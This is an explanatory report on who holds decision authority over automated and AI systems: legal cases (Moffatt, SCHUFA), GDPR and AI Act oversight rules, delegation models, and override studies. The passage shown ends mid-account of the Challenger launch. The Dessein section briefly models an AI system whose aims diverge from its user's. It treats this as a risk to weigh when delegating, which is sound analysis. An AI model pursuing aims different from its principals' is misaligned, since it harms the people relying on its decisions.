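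The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada concerned one small claim and doesn't settle the law. Hedley (2024), in an email to other specialists in private law titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, reads the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that follow a fixed program. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so the tribunal did not decide whether clear terms could have protected it.

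Anyone recording the limits of a power should compare them with what customers see. Moffatt would not have known about an internal memo forbidding the chatbot to vary fares.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A different difficulty arises when one organisation produces an assessment and another acts on it. SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies businesses with scores estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a loan to a woman called OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong.

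SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

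The Court of Justice held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reached this answer by applying the three conditions in Article 22(1):

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble indicates that a decision may include a "measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.
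- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. This was easy to establish for the score, since SCHUFA's system calculated it automatically from personal data.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is too low.

The Court also considered what would follow if scoring were merely a preparatory step. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but OQ could not demand an explanation of an automated decision from it, because it would not have made one. If the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, the bank would owe her an explanation, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

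Credit scoring can still be lawful under the judgment. The Court described Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, but Article 22(2) contains three exceptions. An organisation may make an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German statute on scoring provided the legal authorisation.

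SCHUFA had no formal authority to make a bank refuse OQ a loan, and the judgment did not give it any. But its scores largely determined what banks did, and the Court attached legal duties to this real authority. Although the bank's refusal is still the binding act, anyone tracing the power to bind also has to look at earlier steps, because one of them may legally count as a decision if it leaves little to decide later.

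In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Genicot welcomes the result but finds the test hard to apply. If one bank rejects everyone who scores below a threshold and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the same score could be a decision at the first bank but not at the second. Yet the credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a buyer, which might be an employer or an insurer rather than a bank, will use the score.

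As one solution, Genicot considers treating every credit score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers however the scores are later used. A rule like this would be easier for agencies to follow, but it would also cover scores that a lender had barely looked at. The Court's test avoids this but leaves some cases unclear, because the Court did not specify how often a bank must follow the score before it "draws strongly" on it.

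The Court returned to the right to an explanation on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret must put the claim before the competent authority or court, and cannot simply refuse to answer. On 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied this ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

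### Rules that require both competence and authority

Several rules on human oversight treat competence and authority as separate requirements. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires deployers (the organisations that use high-risk AI systems) to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (Article 26(2)). Neither a specialist who needs permission to ignore a bad output nor a manager who cannot recognise one would qualify. The Act does not specify how much authority is necessary, so deployers have to work out which acts the overseer must be able to prevent or change.

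Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It doesn't give anyone the right to do these things at work. Article 26(2) is needed too, because a stop button is of little use to an overseer whose manager has told her never to press it.

Article 14 also requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces). A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. Both people check whether the match is right, so the rule guards against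 error more than it separates duties.

Article 26(10) comes closer to such a separation. When police use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect, the deployer must ask a court, or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding, to authorise the use, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. The requirement doesn't apply to the first identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts. The judge doesn't need to be skilled at comparing faces, because the judge is deciding whether the police may run the search.

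In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities interpret "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR to mean that a person's involvement takes a decision out of the article only if it is meaningful. They expect the reviewer to have both the authority and the competence to change the decision, though Article 22 itself does not mention competence. Rijo gives the example of a reviewer who approves every score, whose involvement is not enough to take the decision out of Article 22.

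Breaking Article 22 can lead to a large fine. The Dutch regulator found that Uber's systems had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and there is no final ruling. Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reports that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that people are now involved in such decisions.

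The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has proposed a more detailed test in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where "ADM" stands for automated decision-making. To count as meaningfully involved, a person should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
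- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person. If staff check only a sample, the decisions they skip don't have it. The reviewer must also act before the organisation applies the decision. A council officer who reviews a benefit suspension a week after the software imposed it would not count, and neither would the engineer who designed the software. The ICO would count an HR manager who reviews clocking-in data and then decides whether to warn an employee about lateness.

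Organisations may fail such a test without realising it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is.

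### Which duties apply now

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July. The National Law Review gives the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, as 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 14 and 26, including the two-person check, do not bind anyone until those dates.

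Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. The European Commission proposed replacing the article's prohibition with a looser rule. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped this change. That draft was not the final law, but Article 22 still applies unless the EU changes it.

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that on 5 February 2026 the UK replaced its general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards, set out in new Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles also write the test of "meaningful human involvement" into the law. They don't apply to decisions made before that date.

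The ICO's guidance on that test is not final. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the ICO will withdraw the previous version only when it has finished the new one. In November 2026, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described a statutory code of practice on the subject as forthcoming.

| Rule | Competence | Authority | Status |
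|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Necessary competence and training | Necessary authority, with no fixed amount | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, two-person check | Two people who can each verify a match | Both have authority to confirm it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 and guidelines | Competence to change the decision | Authority to change the decision | In force |
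| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D and draft guidance | Understands the system and considers the data | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Law in force, guidance in draft |

### A benefits officer with a fraud score

Suppose the council whose case officer confirms or rejects housing benefit suspensions is in England and bought its software from a private firm. The software gives one tenant's claim a fraud score of 92 out of 100.

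The binding act is still the officer's click on "confirm". It affects the tenant, who may be unable to pay her rent, and her landlord. The power comes from housing benefit regulations, which let a council suspend payments while there is a question about entitlement. The software firm's contract with the council requires the firm to supply scores but gives it no power over the tenant's money.

The officer may use the council's power only if it has been delegated to her. Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council arrange for a committee, an officer or another council to carry out its functions. If this council has delegated suspensions only to team leaders, the officer can recommend one but has no authority to impose it, even though the payment system accepts her click. Section 101 does not mention software, but for many benefits that central government pays, section 2 of the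 Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the decision if an official is responsible for its operation.

The council should write down the limits of the officer's power. Suspending payments doesn't end the award, recover earlier payments or establish that the tenant committed fraud. The council should also record how long a suspension may last and who can lift it.

If the officer sees only the number 92, her click would not be meaningful involvement under the ICO's draft, even if she has the authority, because she cannot consider the data behind the number. The suspension would then be a solely automated decision, and the council would have to give the tenant information about it, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest it. If the score used health data, such as information about a disability, the council would also have to meet one of the stricter conditions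 for automated decisions that use such data.

The firm's role would matter more in the EU. If officers relied on the score to suspend almost every claim that scored above 90, a court might treat the score as the decision, as in the SCHUFA judgment. UK courts need not follow that judgment, because it came after the UK left the EU.

Suppose the screen also shows that the score is high because a second adult appears at the tenant's address. The officer opens the file and finds that the tenant declared this person, a live-in carer, in March. She can leave the payments running, and the council should record what she checked and why she rejected the recommendation.

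## Choosing who should hold the power to permit

The council had given the benefits officer the power to suspend the tenant's payments, so she could leave them running. It could instead have given that power to a fraud specialist, or to a team leader who hears from the specialist first, or it could have required a specialist and an officer to agree. In most arrangements, either the expert decides, someone else decides after taking advice, or both must agree.

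Letting the expert decide saves time and avoids losing detail in explaining the case to someone else. When there is a reason to separate expertise from power, such as a conflict of interest, it is better for someone else to decide with the expert's advice.

Requiring two people to agree before acting makes wrongful action rarer but wrongful inaction more common. Suppose each person approves 10% of the cases they should refuse and refuses 10% of the cases they should approve. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve cuts wrongful approvals to 1% but raises wrongful refusals to 19%. That trade-off may be good for decisions to detain someone in hospital but very bad for decisions to send an ambulance. If one person copies the other, both error rates stay at 10%.

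### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

An organisation can give the power to decide to the person who has the relevant knowledge, or pass the knowledge to the person who has the power. In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) distinguish specific knowledge, which is hard to pass from one person to another, from general knowledge, which is easy to pass on. A price is general knowledge, while an operator's familiarity with the quirks of one machine is specific. It is therefore often easier to let the operator decide when to stop the machine than to teach a manager its quirks.

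Passing on knowledge requires the recipient to understand it well enough to act on it. Buying a physics textbook, for example, doesn't make someone a physicist. People also seldom know in advance which details will matter. After an accident, it may be obvious that a phone call about a sticking valve would have prevented it, but the operator might have had to report hundreds of other details to be sure of mentioning the valve.

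Moving a decision down a hierarchy also has a cost, because employees have aims of their own. Economists use the term "agency costs" for what an organisation spends on getting people to pursue its aims, plus the losses that remain when they don't. In Jensen and Meckling's account, each step down raises agency costs, but it also reduces the cost of poor information until the decision reaches the person with the relevant knowledge. The best place for the decision is where one more step down would add as much in agency costs as it saved in information costs. On these assumptions, that is somewhat above the person who knows most.

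The best place for a decision need not be near the bottom of the organisation, since a chief financial officer may have the specific knowledge for a decision about borrowing. Better technology can move the best place up or down. Jensen and Meckling give the example of Mrs. Fields' Cookies, whose headquarters used detailed store data to direct its shops hour by hour. The retailer J.C. Penney used closed-circuit television to show goods to its store managers, who could then choose their own stock. An AI system that summarises case files for head office could make it easier to centralise decisions, while one that explains complicated rules to front-desk staff could make it easier to delegate them.

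### When the person in charge depends on the expert

Keeping the formal right to decide doesn't guarantee control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal who starts with the right to decide and an agent who investigates possible projects for her. The two may prefer different projects, and some projects would be disastrous. If the principal has learned which project she prefers, she chooses it. Otherwise, she does better to accept the agent's proposal than to pick blindly, provided their interests overlap enough. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

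Suppose the head of a hospital department has to choose a scanner, and a specialist investigates the options. The model needs four quantities:

- *B* is the value to the head of her preferred scanner, here 100.
- *α* is the share of that value she can expect from the specialist's preferred scanner, here 0.8.
- *E* is the chance that the head learns enough to choose for herself, here 0.2.
- *e* is the chance that the specialist does, here 0.5.

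If the head keeps the decision, the expected value to her, before the cost of anyone's effort, is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* = 20 + 32 = 52.

The head makes her own choice 20% of the time and accepts the specialist's choice 40% of the time. In the remaining cases neither knows enough, and they buy nothing. The specialist therefore determines the purchase twice as often as the head, who has the right to make it.

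If the head delegates the decision, the expected value is *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*, or 50. She loses 2 because she can no longer overrule the specialist when both are informed. But a specialist whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate. If delegation raised *e* from 0.5 to 0.6, and the head's own chance of learning enough stayed the same, the value would rise to 56. This stronger incentive is one of the two main benefits of delegation in the model. The other is that people may be more willing to take a job in which they control the decisions that matter to them.

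Neither benefit carries over easily to software. An AI system doesn't investigate a case more thoroughly because an organisation has made its output final. The argument for delegating to it has to rest on accuracy, speed and the staff time it saves. Aghion and Tirole's account of dependence still applies to the staff, however. In their model, overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate, and a reviewer with hundreds of recommendations to get through has little chance to form her own view.

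### A worked case of delegation against advice

An expert whose aims differ slightly from the principal's can also spoil advice by exaggerating. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds that the principal does better by delegating the decision to such an expert than by asking for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

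Suppose a council has to decide how high to build a flood wall. Let *θ*, the "state" in the model, be the height in metres that is best for the council. It is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the council's engineer knows it. Let *y* be the height the council builds. The council's loss is (*y* − *θ*)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The engineer wants the wall to be *b* metres taller than *θ*, where *b* is her bias, so her loss is (*y* − *θ* − *b*)². Both the council and the engineer know *b*.

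If the engineer decides, she builds to *θ* + *b*, and the council always loses *b*². If the council decides without advice, its best choice is half a metre, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Advice is more complicated. Suppose *b* = 0.1. If the council built whatever height the engineer reported, she would report 10 cm too much. The council would expect this and subtract 10 cm, so she would add more. The council therefore can't trust an exact figure, but it can trust a rough report. The most informative credible report is "low" when *θ* is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The council builds to the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When *θ* is exactly 0.3, the engineer wants a wall of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she has nothing to gain by misreporting. The council's average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

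More generally, a report with *N* possible values is credible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, and the council's average loss is then

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

When *N* is 2 or more, the second term alone is at least *b*². Delegation therefore beats advice in this example whenever the advice gives the council any information.

At *b* = 0.3, even a report of "low" or "high" isn't credible, because the engineer would gain by saying "high" too often. The council therefore learns nothing from the advice. Its loss is 0.090 if it delegates and 0.083 if it decides uninformed, so it should keep the decision, though the difference is small. The two options are equally good when *b* is about 0.289.

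| Average loss to the council | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Council decides after the best credible advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Council decides without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Engineer decides, up to a maximum height of 1 − *b* | 0.009 | 0.054 |

The last row shows that limited delegation can beat both full delegation and none. At *b* = 0.3, the council can let the engineer choose any height up to 70 cm. She still uses what she knows about low walls, and the cap limits the damage from her bias towards tall ones. For this to work, the council must know roughly how large her bias is and be able to enforce the cap.

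Requiring the council to agree to each proposal is different from setting a cap in advance. Dessein finds that a principal who keeps a veto is typically worse off than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because the person with the veto knows less than the person making the proposal, and so may block good ones. But this result concerns the principal's own interests, whereas the detention case requires two professionals to agree in order to protect the patient, who is neither the principal nor the expert in Dessein's model.

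### What the calculation leaves out

The engineer in this example knows the right height exactly, and the council knows how biased she is. Neither condition is likely to hold for an AI system, where *b* would be the gap between what the system pursues and what its user wants. Uncertainty about *b* raises the expected loss from delegating, because the loss depends on the square of *b*. If *b* is certainly 0.25, the loss is about 0.063, and the council should delegate. If *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, its average is still 0.25, but the expected loss is 0.125, and the council should keep the decision.

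The example also includes only one decision. An engineer who expects to advise the council for twenty years may report honestly to protect her reputation. The engineer in the example never makes mistakes, unlike real experts.

The calculation's largest omission is legitimacy. It minimises the council's loss but leaves out whether the council is entitled to build the wall or to let an engineer decide for it. If the wall would send floodwater onto a neighbouring farm, the calculation also leaves out the farmer's loss. Jensen and Meckling acknowledge a similar limit in their own work. They define a decision right by whether the state's police powers would back the action, and add that "right" here has no normative content.

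*Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, 2026) proposes conditions that would fill part of this gap. Users should authorise what an AI agent does for them and be able to withdraw that permission, interrupt the agent or refuse its actions. The agent's authority should have clear limits, and users should be able to work out what it did and why. They should also keep enough practical skill to supervise it. The proposal is conceptual, and Mateescu does not test whether delegation goes better when it meets these conditions. It also concentrates on the person who delegates, so the farmer would still need other protection.

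### Managers and judges who overrule a score

The models show that discretion is valuable when a person's knowledge outweighs their bias. Two well-known studies of people who overruled predictive tools found that, in practice, their knowledge often didn't outweigh their bias.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Because the firms adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Testing increased new workers' time in the job by about 15%. Managers who more often chose a lower-rated applicant over an available higher-rated one ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the applicant pools were similar. If managers had made these exceptions mainly because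 they had good private information, their hires should have stayed longer.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have misbehaved if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers used these differences to estimate what the stricter judges' defendants would have done if released. When they overrode the recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

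Both studies examined fixed scores much simpler than current AI systems, so their measurements of the technology are out of date. More recent work also makes the evidence less one-sided. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial that randomly determined whether a judge saw a pretrial risk assessment. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following the assessment alone would generally have been less accurate than the judge's decisions with or without it. The courts and tools differed from those in the earlier bail study, so neither result shows what judges in general would do.

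In a newer hiring experiment, Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Interviews by the AI agent led to 12% more job offers and 17% more workers still employed after 30 days. This is evidence that a machine can improve what the decision-maker knows without holding any power to hire, but it doesn't show whether the recruiters should have kept that power.

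### Why a bad override record doesn't settle who is entitled to decide

An override record covers only the outcomes that researchers chose to count. A judge must consider both the chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime and what weeks in jail would do to someone who has not been convicted. Two judges who agree about the chance of misconduct may lawfully disagree about whether it justifies detention. But this possibility is a weak defence of overrides that are no better than random, because a judge who consistently applied different values would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

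Even a perfect measure of accuracy would be evidence only about knowledge authority. Who holds consequence authority depends on where that authority comes from. A firm that gave its managers discretion over hiring can take it away, and the results of the hiring study would be a good reason to do so. A court administrator can't use the bail study to transfer a judge's power to an algorithm, because that power comes from the law. Legislators could narrow the judge's discretion within constitutional limits, and they might do so because of the study.

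The record still matters to legitimacy. On Estlund's view, a jury that convicted at random would have no authority over the jailer, and a judge's authority is similarly in doubt if the judge's overrides amount to guesswork. That doubt gives whoever has the power to change the arrangement a reason to change it, but it doesn't entitle the owner of a better algorithm to start deciding cases.

Organisations might also let only people with good records override a system, but these people are hard to identify. Someone tossing a coin would be right in at least 18 of 30 overrides about 18% of the time, so a reviewer with that record may be no better than chance.

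### What the human is there to do

Whether a person needs knowledge, power or both depends on why the organisation wants a person there. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe nine roles and complain that lawmakers who require human involvement rarely say which one they mean. The table below lists the roles and what each requires. Crootof and colleagues state some of these requirements, and the rest follow from their descriptions of the roles.

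| Role | Knowledge needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors, bias or a poor fit with the case | Enough to recognise a wrong result | To change the result |
| Act as a backstop when the system fails | Enough to recognise the failure | To stop the system or take over |
| Justify the decision | Insight into how the system reached it | None |
| Protect the dignity of the person affected | Depends on what dignity requires | Depends on what dignity requires |
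| Be accountable | Information and judgement | To make the final decision, with time to do so |
| Show that someone has done something about the risk | None | None |
| Slow the process down | None | To hold up the action |
| Keep a job for a person | None | None |
| Help people use the system | Familiarity with the system | None |

An employee can fill several roles at once, so an organisation can easily give her the duties of one role but only the powers of another. A clerk who has to explain a refusal to an applicant needs to understand the reasons for it but doesn't need the power to reverse it. If the organisation also expects her to catch mistakes, she needs that power and enough information about the applicant. If it will blame her for the result, she needs the power, information, judgement and time to decide differently.

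Crootof and colleagues describe how errors went uncorrected at Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, sometimes without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44% of those involving a human reviewer. The comparison is rough, because the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. Human review may have helped, but with 44% of accusations still wrong, it clearly failed at error correction.

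Lawmakers often choose the human's tasks from lists of what people and machines each do better. Crootof and colleagues call relying on these lists the "MABA-MABA trap", after the phrases "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person may be good at noticing unusual circumstances and still miss them on the four-hundredth screen of the day, because working with the machine has changed the job.

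### Matching ability, authority and responsibility

A useful check on any assignment of roles comes from Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, who take it from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues. For each person in the system,

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over tasks that they are able to perform, and should be responsible only for tasks over which they have authority. Ability includes skill, but also the information, tools and time to use it. (One later sentence in the paper reverses the order of ability and authority, which appears to be a slip.)

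The quantities have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from another. The rule works better as two questions: could this person really do what the arrangement allows her to do, and could she have prevented what the organisation will blame her for? Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say over whom to employ but signs off an AI system's recommendations without assessing the candidates. The manager has authority and responsibility but has lost the ability to use them well.

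The 2017 collision of the USS *John S. McCain* shows how serious a mismatch between authority and knowledge can be. According to Crootof and colleagues, the destroyer's captain put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let crew members unknowingly transfer steering control. The notice showing which station was steering was too small for the helmsmen to spot the mistake. Ten sailors died. The captain had full authority over his ship, and the Navy charged him with homicide, but neither he nor the crew had the information they needed to control the ship.

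An organisation can correct a mismatch between a person's ability and authority by changing either one. The council could improve its benefits officer's ability to decide by giving her the tenant's file as well as the fraud score. If it can't, it should take the final decision away from her and stop holding her responsible for it. More training would not help if the interface still showed her only the score.

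The rule doesn't require the person with authority to be the greatest expert. A manager can buy specialist software without being able to write it, as long as she can question the specialists, compare their answers with the budget and delay the purchase if the answers are poor.

### A sample decision-rights table

Once an organisation has made these choices, it can record them in a decision-rights table, for which Fama and Jensen (1983) provide a good basis. In Jensen and Meckling's summary of that work, people with decision management rights initiate and carry out proposals, while people with decision control rights ratify the proposals and monitor what happens. The table below uses simpler names for these steps and adds a column for advice. Its entries are examples, and an organisation would have to check each one against the source of the power.

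| Action | Propose | Advise | Approve | Carry out | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a housing benefit payment | Fraud-scoring software | Fraud specialist | Case officer with delegated power | Payment system | Team leader who did not handle the case |
| Refund a customer up to £50 | AI agent | None needed | Head of customer service, through a standing rule | AI agent | Auditor, from a weekly sample |
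| Refund a customer more than £50 | AI agent | Customer service adviser | Duty manager, case by case | Payment system | Auditor |
| Hire a call-centre worker | Recruiter, using a test score | Interviewers | Hiring manager | Human resources office | Director who checks how exceptions turned out |
| Close a cracked bridge | Structural engineer | Ambulance service and traffic planners | Head of highways | Highways crew | Council committee |
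| Attack a military target | Targeting staff, with AI analysis | Legal adviser and intelligence officers | Commander with authority over that type of target | Weapon crew | Investigators independent of the commander |

Each entry under "Approve" should name one role rather than "the team", so that it's clear afterwards who can explain the approval. Separation of duties rules out the same name under both "Propose" and "Approve", and people shouldn't review their own decisions. The AI agent can both propose and carry out a small refund because a person has already approved refunds of that kind and set the limit.

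The two refund rows follow an idea from *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), which allocates decision power by risk. An AI system may decide low-risk routine matters and propose decisions on moderate-risk matters under human supervision, but should only support a human decision when the risk is high. This helps to decide how often a person must approve something, but not which person. "Supervision" is also too vague unless the table specifies who must approve what, and when.

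In the military row, the legal adviser has knowledge authority about the law of armed conflict. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to make legal advisers available to commanders, but it gives the advisers no power to command. A commander may therefore be able to order an attack against legal advice, unless the force's own rules give the adviser a veto. But ordering an unlawful attack doesn't make it lawful, and the commander may be prosecuted for it.

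The row also assumes that the weapon waits for approval. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 opinion piece for the Modern War Institute, considers an autonomous system that acts by default and finishes before anyone can intervene. He argues that it has in practice acted without authority, and that the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision." This goes too far if the commander knowingly gave permission beforehand, as when an air defence crew sets its system to fire automatically at incoming missiles. In that case the commander made the binding decision when the crew switched the system to automatic, and the table should record that step, the types of target permitted and how long the permission lasts.

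## Giving experts the power to stop or object

An organisation can usually give many more people the power to stop than the power to proceed. For example, a car factory may let any assembly-line worker stop the line, even though only a few managers can decide what it builds.

Giving experts the power to stop work makes sense because wrongly stopping usually does less harm than wrongly proceeding. A worker who stops the line for no reason delays production by a few minutes, while one who lets a faulty brake through may cause a death. Stopping also takes less knowledge. A mechanic who hears a grinding noise can tell that something is wrong without knowing what it is or how to fix it. The power to stop is also harder to abuse, since it doesn't let anyone carry out their own plans, though a person who can hold up a project can still demand something in return for letting it continue.

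### When stopping pays

Suppose an engineer has to decide whether to halt a job. Let *p* be the chance of an accident if the work continues, *L* the cost of the accident and *C* the cost of a stop. If stopping is certain to prevent the accident, it pays when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If a false stop costs $20,000 and an accident costs $10 million, stopping the job saves money on average when the chance of an accident is above 0.2%. An engineer who is 99% sure that the job is safe should therefore stop it, because the remaining 1% chance of an accident is five times that threshold.

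Many justified stops will therefore prove unnecessary. If engineers stop jobs that each carry a 0.2% risk, 499 of every 500 stops will interrupt work that would have gone well. A manager who reprimands people for those stops in effect tells them to wait for a bigger risk.

The threshold rises if stopping is dangerous. Let *s* be the chance that the stop causes an equally bad accident. Stopping is then worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *C*/*L* + *s*. If *s* is 1%, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. A pilot who loses an engine late in the take-off run may be safer taking off than braking, because too little runway is left. A surgeon cannot safely walk away halfway through an operation. In cases like these, fewer people should have the power to stop, and "stop" should mean moving to a safe state rather than switching everything off. For the same reason, the EU's AI Act will require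 a stop function that brings a system to a halt in a safe state.

### How vetoes add up

Suppose five people can each veto an action, and each wrongly stops 1% of sound actions. If their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of sound actions. At $20,000 a stop, these false alarms cost an average of $980 per sound action, compared with $200 when only one person has a veto.

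More holders also catch more dangerous actions, but each additional holder catches fewer new ones than the one before. The table assumes that each holder notices 60% of dangerous actions.

| Holders of a veto | Sound actions blocked | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 84% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 99.99% |

With the same costs as before, having one person with the power to stop actions is worthwhile if more than about one action in 30,000 is dangerous. Adding a fifth person is worthwhile only if more than about one in 800 is dangerous, because the first four already stop 97% of dangerous actions. These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, so it is better to choose people with different information than five who all read the same gauge.

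### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed how Thiokol came to reverse that recommendation.

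NASA divided responsibility for a launch among four levels:

- At Level IV, contractors such as Thiokol certified in writing that their own parts were ready.
- At Level III, project managers at NASA's centres were responsible for the main components. Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at the Marshall Space Flight Center and reported to Stanley Reinartz.
- At Level II, Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle programme.
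- At Level I, Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, chaired the final readiness review and was at the top of the launch decision chain.

The engineers feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, and make them too slow to seal the joint when the motor fired. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and on that flight hot gas had blown past the first seal in both boosters.

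At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol raised the problem in a telephone conference with Marshall. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, understood that Thiokol was recommending a delay and thought that Aldrich should know. Reinartz understood only that Thiokol had questions. He told the commission that it was his decision not to take the matter to Level II.

A second conference began at about 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained the evidence from earlier flights. Participants asked him to quantify his concerns, and he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that far more had done so on the cold flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme and signed its flight readiness documents, said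 he could not recommend a launch either.

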